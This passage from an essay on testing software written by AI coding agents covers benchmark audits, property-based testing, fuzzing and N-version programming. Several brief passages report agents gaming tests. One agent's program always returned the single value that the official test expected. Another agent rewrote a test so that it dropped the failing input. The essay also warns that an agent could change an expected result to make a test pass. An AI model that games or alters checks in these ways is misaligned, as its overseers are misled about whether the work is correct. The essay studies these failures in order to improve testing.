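Some of these faults may have been impossible to detect from the description. Hamidi and colleagues counted a program as faulty if its output ever differed from the reference program's, and they used a model to search for inputs that exposed differences. As the colon in the file name showed, a reference program can do things that the request barely hints at. If the description doesn't say what happens to an empty list, a model has no basis for predicting the reference program's answer. Hamidi and colleagues don't report how many of the missed faults were undetectable for this reason. Whether or not the description covers a case, somebody who knows what the program is for has to look at the input and decide what should happen.

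### Tests written with hindsight

Models do much better when they are given information about the bug. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests*, Vathana, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash write a test for each of 29 real bugs from the history of Python projects. These tests caught 20 of the 29 (69%). The projects' own human-written tests caught five (17%). Line coverage was similar, at 88.5% for the model's tests and 84.8% for the human ones.

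The result is weak evidence about whether models or people are better at testing. The model had access to a description of the bug and to the change that fixed it, while the people had written their tests before anyone found the bug or without it in mind. The choice of bugs also put the people at a disadvantage, because a bug that existing tests catch usually gets fixed before it can enter such a collection. Vathana and colleagues acknowledge the difference in information and say that the model's advantage disappears without it, so their comparison measures the value of hindsight. Even with access to the fix, the model failed to write a working test for nine of the bugs.

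Known errors are still useful for writing tests. When the first customer complains about a leaked invoice, the employee could paste the complaint into a request and get a test that catches the same fault if it comes back. The employee could do the same with a report of another organisation's leak, such as the one at OpenReview, before anybody complains.

Old tests are a poor guide to new behaviour for the same reason. Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, had three older models make 212 small changes to projects written in C, ran the projects' tests, and then inspected every change by hand. For FFmpeg, a program that processes audio and video, GPT-4o's changes passed in all 56 cases where the researchers could run the tests. But they judged only 10 of its 75 FFmpeg changes correct, so at least 46 of the 56 changes that passed were incorrect. Often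 nobody had added a test for the new behaviour, so the tests checked only that the old behaviour still worked.

### Auditing programs that have passed

In their audit, Yao and colleagues tried to find such errors systematically. Their system, TESTJACK, takes a coding agent's program that has passed all of a benchmark's official tests, then looks for a test that the program should pass but doesn't.

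1. An auditing agent sets up three copies of the project: one with the agent's change, one with the reference solution and one with neither. The unchanged copy reveals which official tests would pass even if nobody had done the task.
2. It breaks the request into separate requirements and notes which of them the official tests cover.
3. It examines the agent's code for suspicious places, such as parts that no official test runs, answers typed in to match the tests, and security problems.
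4. For each suspected fault, it writes a test based on the request. The test must fail on the agent's program and pass on the reference program.
5. A reviewing agent compares the test with the request, without treating the reference program as a guide to what the request requires. It rejects tests that demand anything extra.

A program fails the audit if at least one test remains after all these steps. Of 4,487 programs that had passed their official tests, 1,545 (34.4%) failed the audit.

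| Benchmark | Programs that passed the official tests | Broke a requirement |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 15 (54%) |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 (44%) |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 219 (29%) |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 10 (18%) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 (8%) |

The overall figure depends heavily on DeepSWE, where agents had attempted each of 113 tasks many times. Several attempts at a task often share one mistake, so the 1,545 failures represent far fewer separate gaps in the tests. DeepSWE's 44% is more worrying because its tests were written from scratch to avoid the weaknesses of older benchmarks.

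In one task, an agent had to make Navidrome, a music server, keep track of each album's image files, which required a new database column. The agent wrote the code that finds the images but never created the column, so the program had nowhere to store what it found. The code passed because the only official test checked that the search had found a file called cover.jpg. Older tests in the project failed on the agent's version with a message that the column did not exist, but the benchmark didn't run them. Running all of a project's tests is an easy way to guard against such errors.

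Another task concerned readers' notes on Open Library, an online book catalogue. When moving notes caused conflicts, the program had to report how many. The official test contained only one conflict, and the agent's program always reported 1. A test with two conflicts exposed the error. Yao and colleagues do not claim that the agent meant to cheat, because the wording of the request could also have suggested part of this behaviour.

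The audit also helps to explain the results of Konstantinou and colleagues. It suggests that examining some programs can improve tests, even if seeing the code can also harm them. Yao and colleagues tried a cheaper version of their system, which first wrote tests from the request, the official tests and the reference program, without seeing any agent's work. On three of the benchmarks, these tests caught only 13.4% of the programs that the full audit had rejected. When the system also examined a few agents' programs for each task and ran the resulting tests on all the others, the share rose to 72.4%.

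The code is useful for choosing test inputs, because it shows where the program might go wrong, but it is a bad source of expected results. TESTJACK therefore takes the inputs from a suspicious reading of the code and the expected results from the request.

### Whether the program or the request is at fault

When a program fails a new test, its author can object that nobody asked for that behaviour. Yao and colleagues settle such disputes with a rule:

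- If the request states the requirement, the program is at fault.
- If the request only implies it, they look at all the models that have programs which passed the official tests for the task. A model "skips" the requirement if most of its passing programs fail the new test. If no more than half of the models skip it, the program is at fault.
- If more than half skip it, the request is at fault, and they don't count the failure against the program.

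The idea is that if most models meet a requirement without being told, a reader can infer it. By this rule, 29 of the 113 DeepSWE requests were underspecified. One asked for a text display that follows new entries only while the user is at the end, with a marker to show whether it is "following". The request didn't specify what the marker should show when automatic scrolling is off. The reference program set it to false, while all 30 programs the agents wrote set it to true. Either value is reasonable, and one more sentence in the request would have made clear which one was wanted.

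The two kinds of fault are hard to tell apart in practice. The lighter version of the system rejected 1,863 programs on the three benchmarks, but the full audit had rejected only about half of those. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to underspecified requests.

Counting models is also a doubtful way to find out what a person could have inferred. Yao and colleagues concede that models may recognise a requirement but skip it because untested behaviour isn't rewarded, or may all misread the request in the same way. If most models left the ownership check out of the invoice function, the rule would place the fault in the employee's request. That might be a fair way to score a model, but whoever is at fault, somebody who has to use the program still needs to decide what it should do where a requirement is ambiguous.

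The audit's other limitation is that it needs a correct reference program. The reference program has to pass every test the auditing agent writes, which guards against wrong expected results. But if the reference program breaks a requirement too, the system discards the test that would have revealed the fault. Suppose the company used its old invoice page as the reference, and that page also failed to check ownership. A test that requires the page to refuse customer 12 would fail on the old page, so the system would discard it. Even respected references can have such faults, since some of the reviewers' supposed false alarms about Django turned out to be real defects in the official solution.

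### What a program must not do

Security consists largely of things a program must not do, such as show a customer someone else's invoice, let a visitor run commands on the server, or write a password to a log. People rarely test for these because nobody plans to use the program that way, and a demonstration goes just as well without such tests. The habit of testing cases that should work, which misled Wason's students, does the most harm in security.

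Some benchmarks now score function and security separately. SusVibes, which Songwen Zhao, Danqing Wang and colleagues published in December 2025, consists of 200 feature requests from open-source projects. The people who originally built each feature had introduced a security flaw. One set of tests checks that the feature works and another checks for the flaw. A coding agent running Claude 4 Sonnet produced a working solution in 61% of tasks, but a secure one in only 10.5%. Functional tests alone would therefore have passed about six solutions for every secure one. Adding hints about the likely flaw to the request did not solve the problem.

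BaxBench, by Mark Vero, Niels Mündler and colleagues (2025), tests the programs that run behind websites. Its designers wrote attacks and launched them at each model's programs that worked correctly in normal use. On average, they broke into about half of them. Both benchmarks tested models that are now more than a year old, and SusVibes is harder than everyday work because it includes only features that people had already gotten wrong, so the gap between working and secure is more informative than the exact rates.

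The designers of these benchmarks could write security tests because they knew which flaws to look for. Someone testing a new program can work out some of the flaws to look for by asking who would gain from misusing it. For the invoice function, a customer's competitor would like to see the prices on that customer's invoices. The competitor also has an account, so the test is to log in as one customer and request the other's invoice. Each such test covers only one of the 9,990,000 forbidden combinations, whereas a property can cover all of them.

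Generated code sometimes assumes that a package exists when it doesn't, and tests can miss this unstated assumption for another reason. Packages are pieces of software that people publish under a name in a public index, and programmers usually install them rather than write everything themselves. In "We Have a Package for You!" (2024), Joseph Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models generate 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The researchers counted 205,474 different invented names.

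When a model invents a package name, the mistake is easy to notice at first, because the installation fails. But anyone can register an unused name. When Spracklen and colleagues repeated requests that had produced invented names, 43% of the names came up again in all ten repetitions, so an attacker can find out which names models tend to invent and publish harmful software under them. The security researcher Bar Lanyado showed that people would install a package published this way by uploading an empty one under an invented name, huggingface-cli, which received more than 30,000 downloads in three months.

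If the attacker's package also does what the programmer wanted, every functional test passes. The code relies on the assumption that the name belongs to somebody trustworthy, and the program's output won't reveal if that assumption is false. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and coding agents can now look a name up before using it. A lookup reveals when nobody has registered a name, but not when an attacker has registered it. Before anyone installs a new package, a person or an automatic check should compare it with the company's approved list and, if it isn't there, look at who publishes it.

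### Finding the test for the invoice function

A simple way to write such tests is to take an existing test and change one input at a time. The employee already has a test in which customer 12 requests invoice 117. If they keep the invoice and change the customer to 13, they have to fill in a new expected result, and doing so will almost certainly remind them of the ownership rule, even if they didn't suspect a fault. This method works for any function with more than one input, and it is especially worth trying where the code seems to ignore one of them.

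For every permission, the employee can also ask what is prohibited. If a customer may read their own invoices, who may not read them? If a parent company may read its subsidiaries' invoices, may a subsidiary read its parent's? Words such as "any" and "everywhere" deserve similar attention. One DeepSWE request called for a new way of storing cookies, the small records that websites keep in a browser. It had to work anywhere the existing software accepted cookies. There were two such places, but the official tests tried only one, and nine agents' programs failed in the other.

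Suppose customer 30 is the parent company of customer 31. From the fuller request that the employee wrote earlier, they might arrive at these tests:

| Request | Expected result | What prompts the test |
|---|---|---|
| Customer 12, invoice 117 (their own) | Invoice 117 | Ordinary use |
| Customer 13, invoice 117 (customer 12's) | "No such invoice" | Changing only the customer |
| Customer 12, invoice 10,001 (doesn't exist) | "No such invoice" | Asking if a refusal reveals which numbers are in use |
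| Customer 30, invoice 305 (its subsidiary's) | Invoice 305 | The accounts department's rule |
| Customer 31, invoice 295 (its parent's) | "No such invoice" | Reversing that rule |

The original function passes the two tests in which the right customers request invoices 117 and 305, and fails the other three. It passes the subsidiary test only because it gives every invoice to everybody. A function that refused everyone would pass the three tests that expect a refusal and fail the two that expect an invoice, so the employee needs both kinds of test. They should run the tests on the old function before replacing it, because a test that passes there when it should fail is faulty.

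A model can do much of this work, as long as the expected results don't come from the code. The employee can start a new conversation, give the model only the request, and ask for tests. They can then show a model the code and ask for more inputs that might cause errors, with the expected results left blank. The employee should fill in the blanks before seeing what the program returns, because an answer already on the screen is easy to accept. If they don't know what a result should be, they can ask the accounts department.

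The employee should also tell the coding agent not to change an expected result without asking. Otherwise, when the test with customer 13 fails, the agent could make it pass by changing the expected result from a refusal to invoice 117.

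## Testing general properties with machine-made inputs

The employee had to think of each of those tests. A computer can make up thousands of requests a second, so nobody needs to imagine customer 12 asking for invoice 500. But somebody still has to tell the computer how to recognise a wrong answer. Fuzzing looks for crashes, property-based testing checks a general rule, metamorphic testing compares a program's answers with each other, and differential testing compares them with another program's answers.

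### Fuzzing

Fuzzing means running a program on a very large number of random inputs and watching for crashes. AFL, a widely used fuzzer, works roughly like this:

1. The tester supplies a few sample inputs, such as small image files, and a harness, which is a short program that passes inputs to the program under test.
2. The fuzzer changes the samples at random points and runs the program on the results.
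3. It records the path that each input takes through the code, and keeps any input that takes a new path as a starting point for further changes.
4. If the program crashes, the fuzzer saves the input responsible.

The tester doesn't have to think of the damaged file that crashes the program, but does have to supply the harness and make errors visible. A C program can read memory that belongs to other data and keep running without any sign of an error. Testers therefore often add a sanitizer, a tool that stops the program when such an error occurs.

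If the employee fuzzes the original invoice function, the fuzzer will soon try invoice 10,001. That invoice doesn't exist, so the function stops with an error, which exposes the unstated assumption that customers enter only numbers that exist. But in a million random requests for existing invoices, the function would return other customers' invoices about 999,000 times, and the fuzzer would report nothing because the function wouldn't crash.

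Setting up a good fuzzing campaign used to take a specialist weeks. *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day*, a field report from the security company Trail of Bits, describes an OpenAI model doing it in a day for zlib, a thoroughly reviewed data-compression library. The model wrote harnesses for a dozen entry points and found several vulnerabilities. Its most successful harness found errors that arise only when the operating system can't accept data as fast as zlib supplies it, a condition few testers would think of. The model also found a crash but decided not to report it, because triggering it would require another program to call zlib in a very unlikely way. That decision was probably sensible, but it relies on an environment assumption that someone who knows those other programs should check.

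### Property-based testing

In property-based testing, the tester writes down a property, a general statement that must hold for every permitted input, and a tool checks it on many generated inputs. Well-known tools include QuickCheck, which appeared in 2000 for the language Haskell, and Hypothesis for Python. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, express the idea as

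for every x: pre(x) ⇒ P(x, f(x))

where pre(x) means that the input x is permitted, f(x) is the program's output and P is the property. The sign ⇒ means "implies". There are usually too many inputs to try them all, so the tool tries a sample.

The choice of property matters. *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sorting function that loses repeated numbers, so that 3, 1, 3 becomes 1, 3. The result is in order, so a test that checks only the order will pass however many lists it tries. The tester also has to require that the result contain the same numbers as the input, including repeats. Hypothesis then finds a list that fails and shrinks it by looking for a smaller input that still fails. Here it would probably end up with 0, 0.

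For the invoice function, leaving aside subsidiaries, the employee could write:

```
@given(customers, numbers)
def test_only_owner(customer, number):
    answer = get_invoice(customer, number)
    if owner[number] != customer:
        assert answer == "No such invoice"
```

The first line makes Hypothesis pick a random customer number from 1 to 1,000 and a random invoice number from 1 to 10,000. The last line makes the test fail unless the answer is a refusal. Since 99.9% of the combinations are forbidden, the original function will almost certainly fail on the first input. Hypothesis might then shrink the failure to customer 1 asking for invoice 11, which belongs to customer 2.

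Without the last two lines, the test could run all 10,000,000 combinations and never fail. Bad inputs were easy to find because nearly every input is bad, but the employee lacked the rule.

The tester also has to supply a generator, which draws the inputs. The employee needs a second property, that owners do receive their invoices. Hypothesis tries 100 inputs per run by default. If it drew customers and invoices independently and evenly, about 90% of runs would include no customer asking for their own invoice and would leave the second property unchecked. The generator should instead draw an invoice and then look up its owner.

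Exceptions are even easier to miss. When customer 30 is the parent company of customer 31, the accounts department's rule affects only ten of the 10,000,000 combinations. If the employee forgets it when writing the property, a random input has a one in a million chance of revealing the mistake. Random testing is good at finding common violations of a rule the tester has stated, but it is a poor way to discover that the rule has an exception.

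### Metamorphic testing

A tester who doesn't know the right output for any particular input may still know how outputs should relate. Metamorphic testing uses such relations. The tester runs the program, changes the input in a known way, runs the program again and compares the two outputs. For example, the sine of x must equal the sine of π − x, so a tester can check a sine function without knowing the correct value for either input.

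Naziri and colleagues describe a test of this kind for cronie, a program that runs jobs at set times. According to its manual, the schedule "@weekly" means the same as "0 0 * * 0", so both must produce the same list of times. Another test checked that a language model's response doesn't depend on which other requests the server is handling. There is no single correct response to compare it with, but the response should be the same with and without the other requests.

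For the invoice function, the tester could pick an invoice and two unrelated customers, and require that at most one of them receive it. The original function fails every time, because it gives the invoice to both. The tester doesn't need to know who owns the invoice, so a contractor with no access to the customer records could run this test. But the contractor would still need to know that invoices are private, and a function that gave each invoice to exactly one wrong customer would pass. Other relations would not expose the fault. For example, the original function correctly gives the same answer when the same customer asks for the same invoice twice.

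### Differential testing

In differential testing, the tester gives the same inputs to two programs and investigates every difference in their outputs. Often one program is an older one that people already trust. This method doesn't require written expected results or even a stated rule, but someone has to supply the older program and decide which differences are intended.

One test in the study by Naziri and colleagues compared a text-replacement function in the database ArangoDB with Python's own. The generator happened to produce an empty text as input, so nobody had to think of that case. Python returned an empty text, while ArangoDB returned "null", its marker for a missing value. ArangoDB's developers merged a correction the next day.

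If the company's old invoice page refuses other customers' requests, comparing the new function with it will immediately expose the missing check, even if nobody remembers why the old page has one. The comparison won't expose the omission if the old page lacks the check too.

### Models that propose the properties

People who can't think of a property can ask a model for one. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, had a coding agent test 100 Python packages. The agent read the code and documentation, proposed properties, wrote Hypothesis tests for them, ran the tests and judged whether each failure was a real bug. It produced 984 reports at an average cost of $5.56 each.

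Many of the bugs were simple once somebody had stated the property. A function in NumPy, the main numerical library for Python, draws random numbers from a distribution that has no negative values, but rounding errors sometimes made it return a negative number. A function in another package split a dictionary (a table of names and values) into chunks. Joining the chunks should have given back the original, but the function returned the first chunk over and over.

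Naziri and colleagues later tested the same agent with a newer model, Claude Opus 5, on databases, compilers and other programs, most of which take input written in their own language. They compared it with a simpler tool, Proptest-AI, which writes tests from documentation but never runs them. The share of false alarms depended heavily on how much sorting was done before counting.

| What people judged | Real bugs | False alarms |
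|---|---|---|
| Maaz and colleagues: 50 reports, sampled from the 80% that a model ranked highest | 28 (56%) | 22 (44%) |
| Maaz and colleagues: the 21 top-ranked reports | 18 (86%) | 3 (14%) |
| Naziri and colleagues: 30 test failures, Maaz and colleagues' agent | 9 (30%) | 21 (70%) |
| Naziri and colleagues: 30 test failures, Proptest-AI | 4 (13%) | 26 (87%) |

Naziri and colleagues had a model sort the failures, then read and reproduced the remaining candidates and reported 180 bugs to the programs' developers. The developers confirmed 109, rejected three, and had not yet responded to the other 68. Other people had already reported 44 of the confirmed bugs. Of the 180, 24 were crashes or similar failures. The rest were wrong results, which a fuzzer that looks only for crashes would have missed. For example, a cronie schedule for every second day of the week, starting on Sunday, also listed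 a run at midnight on Monday.

Some false alarms came from properties that sounded obvious. Maaz and colleagues' agent reported a bug because a function for the date of Easter sometimes returned a day other than Sunday. The maintainers said this was intended because the function can use a different calendar. The agent also tested a type called LookupDict as if it should behave like a dictionary, but its maintainer had never meant it to. Even the two researchers who judged the sampled reports often disagreed at first about which were valid.

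To limit such errors, the agent's instructions allow only properties that the code or its documentation claims to have. Naziri and colleagues found that 78% of its tests checked a property found in the documentation, and another 14% checked one found in the code. This restriction is reasonable for published software, but an agent that follows it might not test ownership in the invoice function, because nobody has documented the rule. For a company's own program, it would be better for the agent to list plausible but undocumented properties separately, so that the employee can accept or reject them.

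A good property can still fail to expose a bug if the generator doesn't produce the inputs that trigger it. Jing and colleagues planted 365 bugs in Python libraries and gave agents only the documentation as a guide to correct behaviour. Told to write property-based tests, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 83% of the bugs. Claude Opus 4.8 found 81% with the same instructions, but only 39% when asked simply for a failing test, because it usually stopped after finding one bug.

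Jing and colleagues examined a sample of bugs that agents' property-based tests had missed. In 31% of cases, filters threw away exactly the inputs that would have triggered the bug, and in another 31%, generators drew values from the wrong range. An employee could easily make the filtering mistake by telling Hypothesis to discard requests for other customers' invoices as "invalid". The test would then pass on the faulty function. Naziri and colleagues saw an agent find a failure in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and then write a final test that no longer generated the input that caused it. A reviewer should therefore read the filters as carefully as the property, and ask the agent to report every kind of input it excluded.

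### An old program as a record of assumptions

The port of Bun shows how much an old program and its tests can contribute. Bun runs JavaScript programs and includes tools for building and testing them. Sumner, who created Bun, describes the port in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). In May 2026, about 64 copies of Claude at a time translated 535,496 lines of code from Zig into Rust, and Sumner merged the result after 11 days. Sumner works at Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun.

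The agents had both Bun's old code and its existing test suite as records of what Bun was supposed to do. They translated the code file by file, and other agents checked each new file against the original. The test suite was written in TypeScript, so it worked on the new version unchanged. On one Linux system, its 60,624 tests made almost 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the port only when every test passed on all six platforms, with none skipped or deleted. The agent that translated the shopping mall system also had the old code, but it omitted many of the code's rules.

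By July, people had found 19 faults that the port had introduced, and the team had fixed all of them. Sumner explains four in detail:

| Situation | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Text in a two-byte encoding ends with an odd byte | Ignored the last byte | Crashed |
| A project has a very large number of long file names | Had room for 8.4 million | Had room for 270,272, then crashed |
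| The code performs an action inside a check | Always performed the action | Left it out of release builds, which broke live page updates in some projects |
| Bun displays a package name as a link | Displayed "oxfmt" | Displayed "oxfmtr" |

According to Sumner, most of the 19 came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. For example, Zig's "assert" always runs the code inside its brackets, while Rust's "debug_assert!" removes that code from the version people download. The agents had relied on the assumption that similar text does similar things, and the tests happened not to cover these cases.

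Running both versions on the same random bytes would probably have exposed the crash on odd-length text. It would have been much less likely to reveal the limit on file names, because random tests tend to use small inputs. Someone reading the code and asking why each constant had its value would have had a better chance of finding that limit. An agent had set the size of a storage block to 64, where the old code used 2,048, and had left a comment calling the new value a stand-in.

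The tests also checked for behavior that nobody required. One gave Bun a configuration file with 25,000 nested tables and expected an error, since the old version would otherwise run out of memory for nested calls. The new version needed less of that memory and read the file, so the test failed. The requirement was presumably that Bun shouldn't crash, but whoever wrote the test had treated the old version's limit as the correct result.

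The old program was also sometimes wrong. The Rust version fixes 128 bugs that are present in the last Zig version, and a comparison of the two would report each fix as a difference. Prisma, a company that runs its customers' applications on Bun, found one of these bugs. Its service pauses idle machines and resumes them later. After a pause, the old Bun still counted its dead database connections as live, so new queries waited forever without an error. The old code relied on the environment assumption that the machine never stops. A faithful copy would have had the same bug, and a comparison on a machine that keeps running would have shown no difference.

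Using another program as the standard can have similar drawbacks. The release notes for Bun 1.4.1 describe a security problem in how it checked a website's identity. Bun sometimes used a name from the request's header, which an outsider may be able to influence, when it should have used the name in the web address. Bun tries to match the behaviour of Node.js, but one part of Node.js also used the header, while another used the address. Bun would have passed or failed a differential test depending on which part the tester had chosen.

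Since the port, the team has also been fuzzing all of Bun's parsers, the parts that read code and configuration files. After 100 billion runs, the fuzzing had led to about 15 proposed fixes, which people reviewed.

### Right answers, far too slowly

A program can return correct answers and still be too slow to be useful. gu-log's *Your LLM Isn't Writing Correct Code* (2026), a retelling of another author's analysis, describes an AI-written version of SQLite, a database program that runs inside other software. Looking up rows by their ID took about 20,000 times as long as in the original. SQLite detects when a table's ID column is also the key by which it stores the rows, and goes almost straight to the right row. The AI-written version didn't detect this, so it read the whole table for every lookup. A second fault made adding rows 1,857 times slower.

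In gu-log's example, 100 lookups in a table of 100 rows should take about 700 steps, but reading the whole table each time takes 10,000. That is 14 times as many, so it explains a 20,000-fold slowdown only if each step also took far longer. But with a million rows, a lookup would take about 20 steps in the original and up to a million in the new version.

A test that compares only answers can't detect slow code unless the program takes so long that the test times out. The programmer has to state that speed matters, and can do this with a metamorphic test without choosing an exact time limit. The tester can make the table a thousand times larger and require that a lookup take only slightly longer. Timing the original and the new version on the same queries would also work.

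A more recent attempt went much better. Hyrax's *Harness > Model* (2026) reports that in July 2026, agents run by the company Cursor rebuilt SQLite from its 835-page manual and passed all of a large test suite that Cursor had held back. Each of four combinations of models did this, at costs from $1,339 to $10,565. This is strong evidence that agents can now turn a detailed manual into a program that gives the right answers. The suite compares answers, though, so anyone who wanted to use the program would have to measure its speed separately.

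### Estimating what is left to find

A fuzzer can run forever, so the tester has to decide when to stop. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, borrows a method from ecology. Biologists who catch insects in a forest can't count the species they have missed, but if many species have turned up only once, there are probably many more to find. Böhme treats each input as an insect and each behaviour of the program, such as a path through its code, as a species. The Good-Turing estimate is then

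chance that the next run shows a new behaviour ≈ (behaviours seen exactly once) ÷ (number of runs)

Böhme ran AFL on libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads images, with a sanitizer to expose memory errors.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
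| Inputs needed for one new path, on average | 142,000 | 1.3 million |

Neither column of the table includes a crash, and none occurred in a week of fuzzing. Any crash would have counted as a new behaviour, so the estimate also limits the chance of a crash. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) states that when no error has appeared, the Good-Turing estimate is an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes one. After 24 hours, that chance was therefore at most about 0.8 in a million.

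The bound applies only to inputs chosen the way this fuzzer chooses them. An attacker who studies the code doesn't pick inputs at random, and may need only one. AFL also changes how it chooses inputs based on earlier results, while the estimate works best if every input comes from the same pool. Böhme found that the estimates were still fairly accurate and improved as the fuzzer ran longer.

More importantly for unstated assumptions, the bound covers only errors that the oracle can recognise. Suppose the employee runs the original invoice function on 1,000 random combinations of an existing customer and an existing invoice, and counts paths through the code. The function has only one path, so no path appears exactly once, and the estimated chance that the next request will take a new path is 0 ÷ 1,000, or zero. That estimate is correct, but about 999 of the 1,000 requests gave a customer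 somebody else's invoice.

Counting something else doesn't help by itself. If the employee counts each distinct invoice as a separate behaviour, about 905 invoices will have appeared exactly once, and the estimate rises to about 90%. This estimate is also correct, since the next request will probably return an invoice that hasn't yet appeared in the test. But both estimates would be the same if every invoice had gone to its rightful owner.

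## Comparing independently written programs

Differential testing needs a second program to compare with, and a company that is building something new usually has none. Models now write small programs cheaply, so the company can have several written from the same specification and run them all on the same inputs. Engineers call this N-version programming, where N is the number of programs. Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed it in 1978 to keep critical systems running despite software faults.

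A system with three or more versions can use the majority's output, while a system with two can only detect that they differ and do something safe. On the Airbus A310, two programs control the slats and flaps, and the system disconnects if their outputs stay too far apart. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and any disagreement turned the lights red.

Suppose that each of three versions fails on one input in 1,000, and that they fail independently, meaning that one version's failure on an input doesn't change the chance that another fails on it. A vote goes wrong only if at least two versions fail together, which would happen on about three inputs in a million. If the versions tend to fail on the same inputs, most of this improvement over a single version disappears.

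### The 1986 experiment

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification, without discussing it with each other. The program, part of a simplified anti-missile system, read up to 100 points from a radar, checked 15 mostly geometric conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor.

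Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran it on another million random inputs. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 results differed from those of a 28th program, which had already run on several million cases in an earlier experiment.

Of the students' 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, and six of those never failed. But at least two programs failed on each of 1,255 inputs, and on two of those inputs, eight programs failed. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives 127 as the number of shared failures expected if the programs had failed independently. Programs from one university failed on some of the same inputs as programs from the other, so a common teacher can't be the whole explanation.

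More than one student made the same mistake in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can check this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which must be either 0 or 180 degrees, but these students forgot the 180-degree case. The mistake made one program fail 231 times and another only 37 times, because the rest of their code differed. Whenever the second program failed, the first did too.

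Knight and Leveson did not think any of the shared mistakes came from the specification, which researchers had already corrected after the earlier experiment. They also did not conclude that voting was useless. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that groups of three of these programs were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some groups were less reliable than some single programs.

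### The same task for coding agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with coding agents instead of students. The study used 23 models in five agent systems. Each model attempted the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69 attempts. Of these, 48 passed the 200 tests. In 12 of the other 21, the agent did not produce the required program.

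| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs in the main test | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per program, in a million inputs | 702 | 387 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Inputs on which at least two programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | 127 | 115.36 |

Both experiments calculate the expected number from the programs' individual failure rates:

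expected number = 1,000,000 × (1 − P₀ − P₁)

If failures are independent, P₀ is the chance that no program fails on a random input, and P₁ is the chance that exactly one does.

The agents' programs had 3.7 times as many shared failures as would be expected if they failed independently, compared with ten times for the students' programs. The lower ratio doesn't mean that the agents' failures were closer to independent, because about 85 of the 115 expected shared failures come from one program that failed 10,469 times. A program that fails so often will overlap with others by chance. Among the 13 programs written in Pascal, which don't include that one, 2.7 shared failures would be expected and there were 419.

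Most of the shared failures came from a mistake in geometry. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct test uses the smallest circle that contains the points, but many of the agents' programs used the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. For example, a circle of radius 5 around (5, 0) contains the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the permitted radius is 8, the points fit, but a program with this mistake reports that they don't.

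The two circles are the same unless one angle of the triangle is greater than 90 degrees, so the mistake often has no effect. A fault that causes 419 failures in a million inputs has only about an 8% chance of showing up in 200 random tests.

A rule about angles caused a different kind of shared failure. People can measure the angle between two lines on either side, and the two measurements add up to 360 degrees. The specification required programs to check whether an angle was far enough from 180 degrees, but did not make clear which side to measure. The choice makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but every program had to use a supplied function that treats nearly equal numbers as equal, and with this function the two measurements can give different answers in borderline cases. Programs by Gemini 3.1 Pro measured the opposite side from the reference program. The specification allowed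 both readings, so whoever wrote the reference program had also relied on an unstated assumption, but Ron and colleagues counted the Gemini programs as failing.

Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That is fair for the angle rule, but the circle conditions were clear enough and the agents got the geometry wrong. A better specification would therefore help prevent errors with the angle rule, but probably not with the circle conditions.

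### What voting achieved

The researchers then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and counted the inputs on which at least two members failed. The average fell from 387.44 failures for a single program to 130.99 for a group. The share with no failures rose from 56% of single programs to 68% of groups. But the worst groups failed on 419 inputs.

The published figures are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs failing on the same 419 inputs and two others failing together on ten more. Any group of three with at least two of the 18 would then give a wrong majority answer on all 419 inputs. There are 5,406 such groups, and another 46 contain the two programs that share ten failures. The total, 5,452, is exactly the number of groups that had any failures. The 419 failures must come from the circle mistake, because the Rust programs also shared 419 failures and went wrong only on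 the two circle conditions.

The fall in the average looks less impressive because much of it comes from outvoting the one program with 10,469 failures. Without that program, by the same calculation, voting would have reduced the average only from about 173 to about 123. None of the 11 programs by OpenAI's Codex agent failed on any input, so someone who chose Codex would have gained nothing from a vote. Voting is more useful as protection for someone who can't tell which program is the poor one.

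### Why isolated authors fail together

The agents in this experiment could not see each other's work, so copying can't explain the result. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) had already shown mathematically that writing programs in isolation does not guarantee that they fail independently.

Imagine all the programs that people or models might write from a specification. The difficulty of an input x, written θ(x), is the share of those programs that fail on it. If someone picks two programs at random, the chance that both fail on x is θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

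P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the value expected under independence. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult, which is far from true of any real task.

Suppose that half of all versions fail on 1% of inputs and that none fail on the rest.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
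|---|---|---|
| Mean failure rate | 0.01 × 0.5 | 0.5% |
| Shared failure if independent | 0.005² | 0.0025% |
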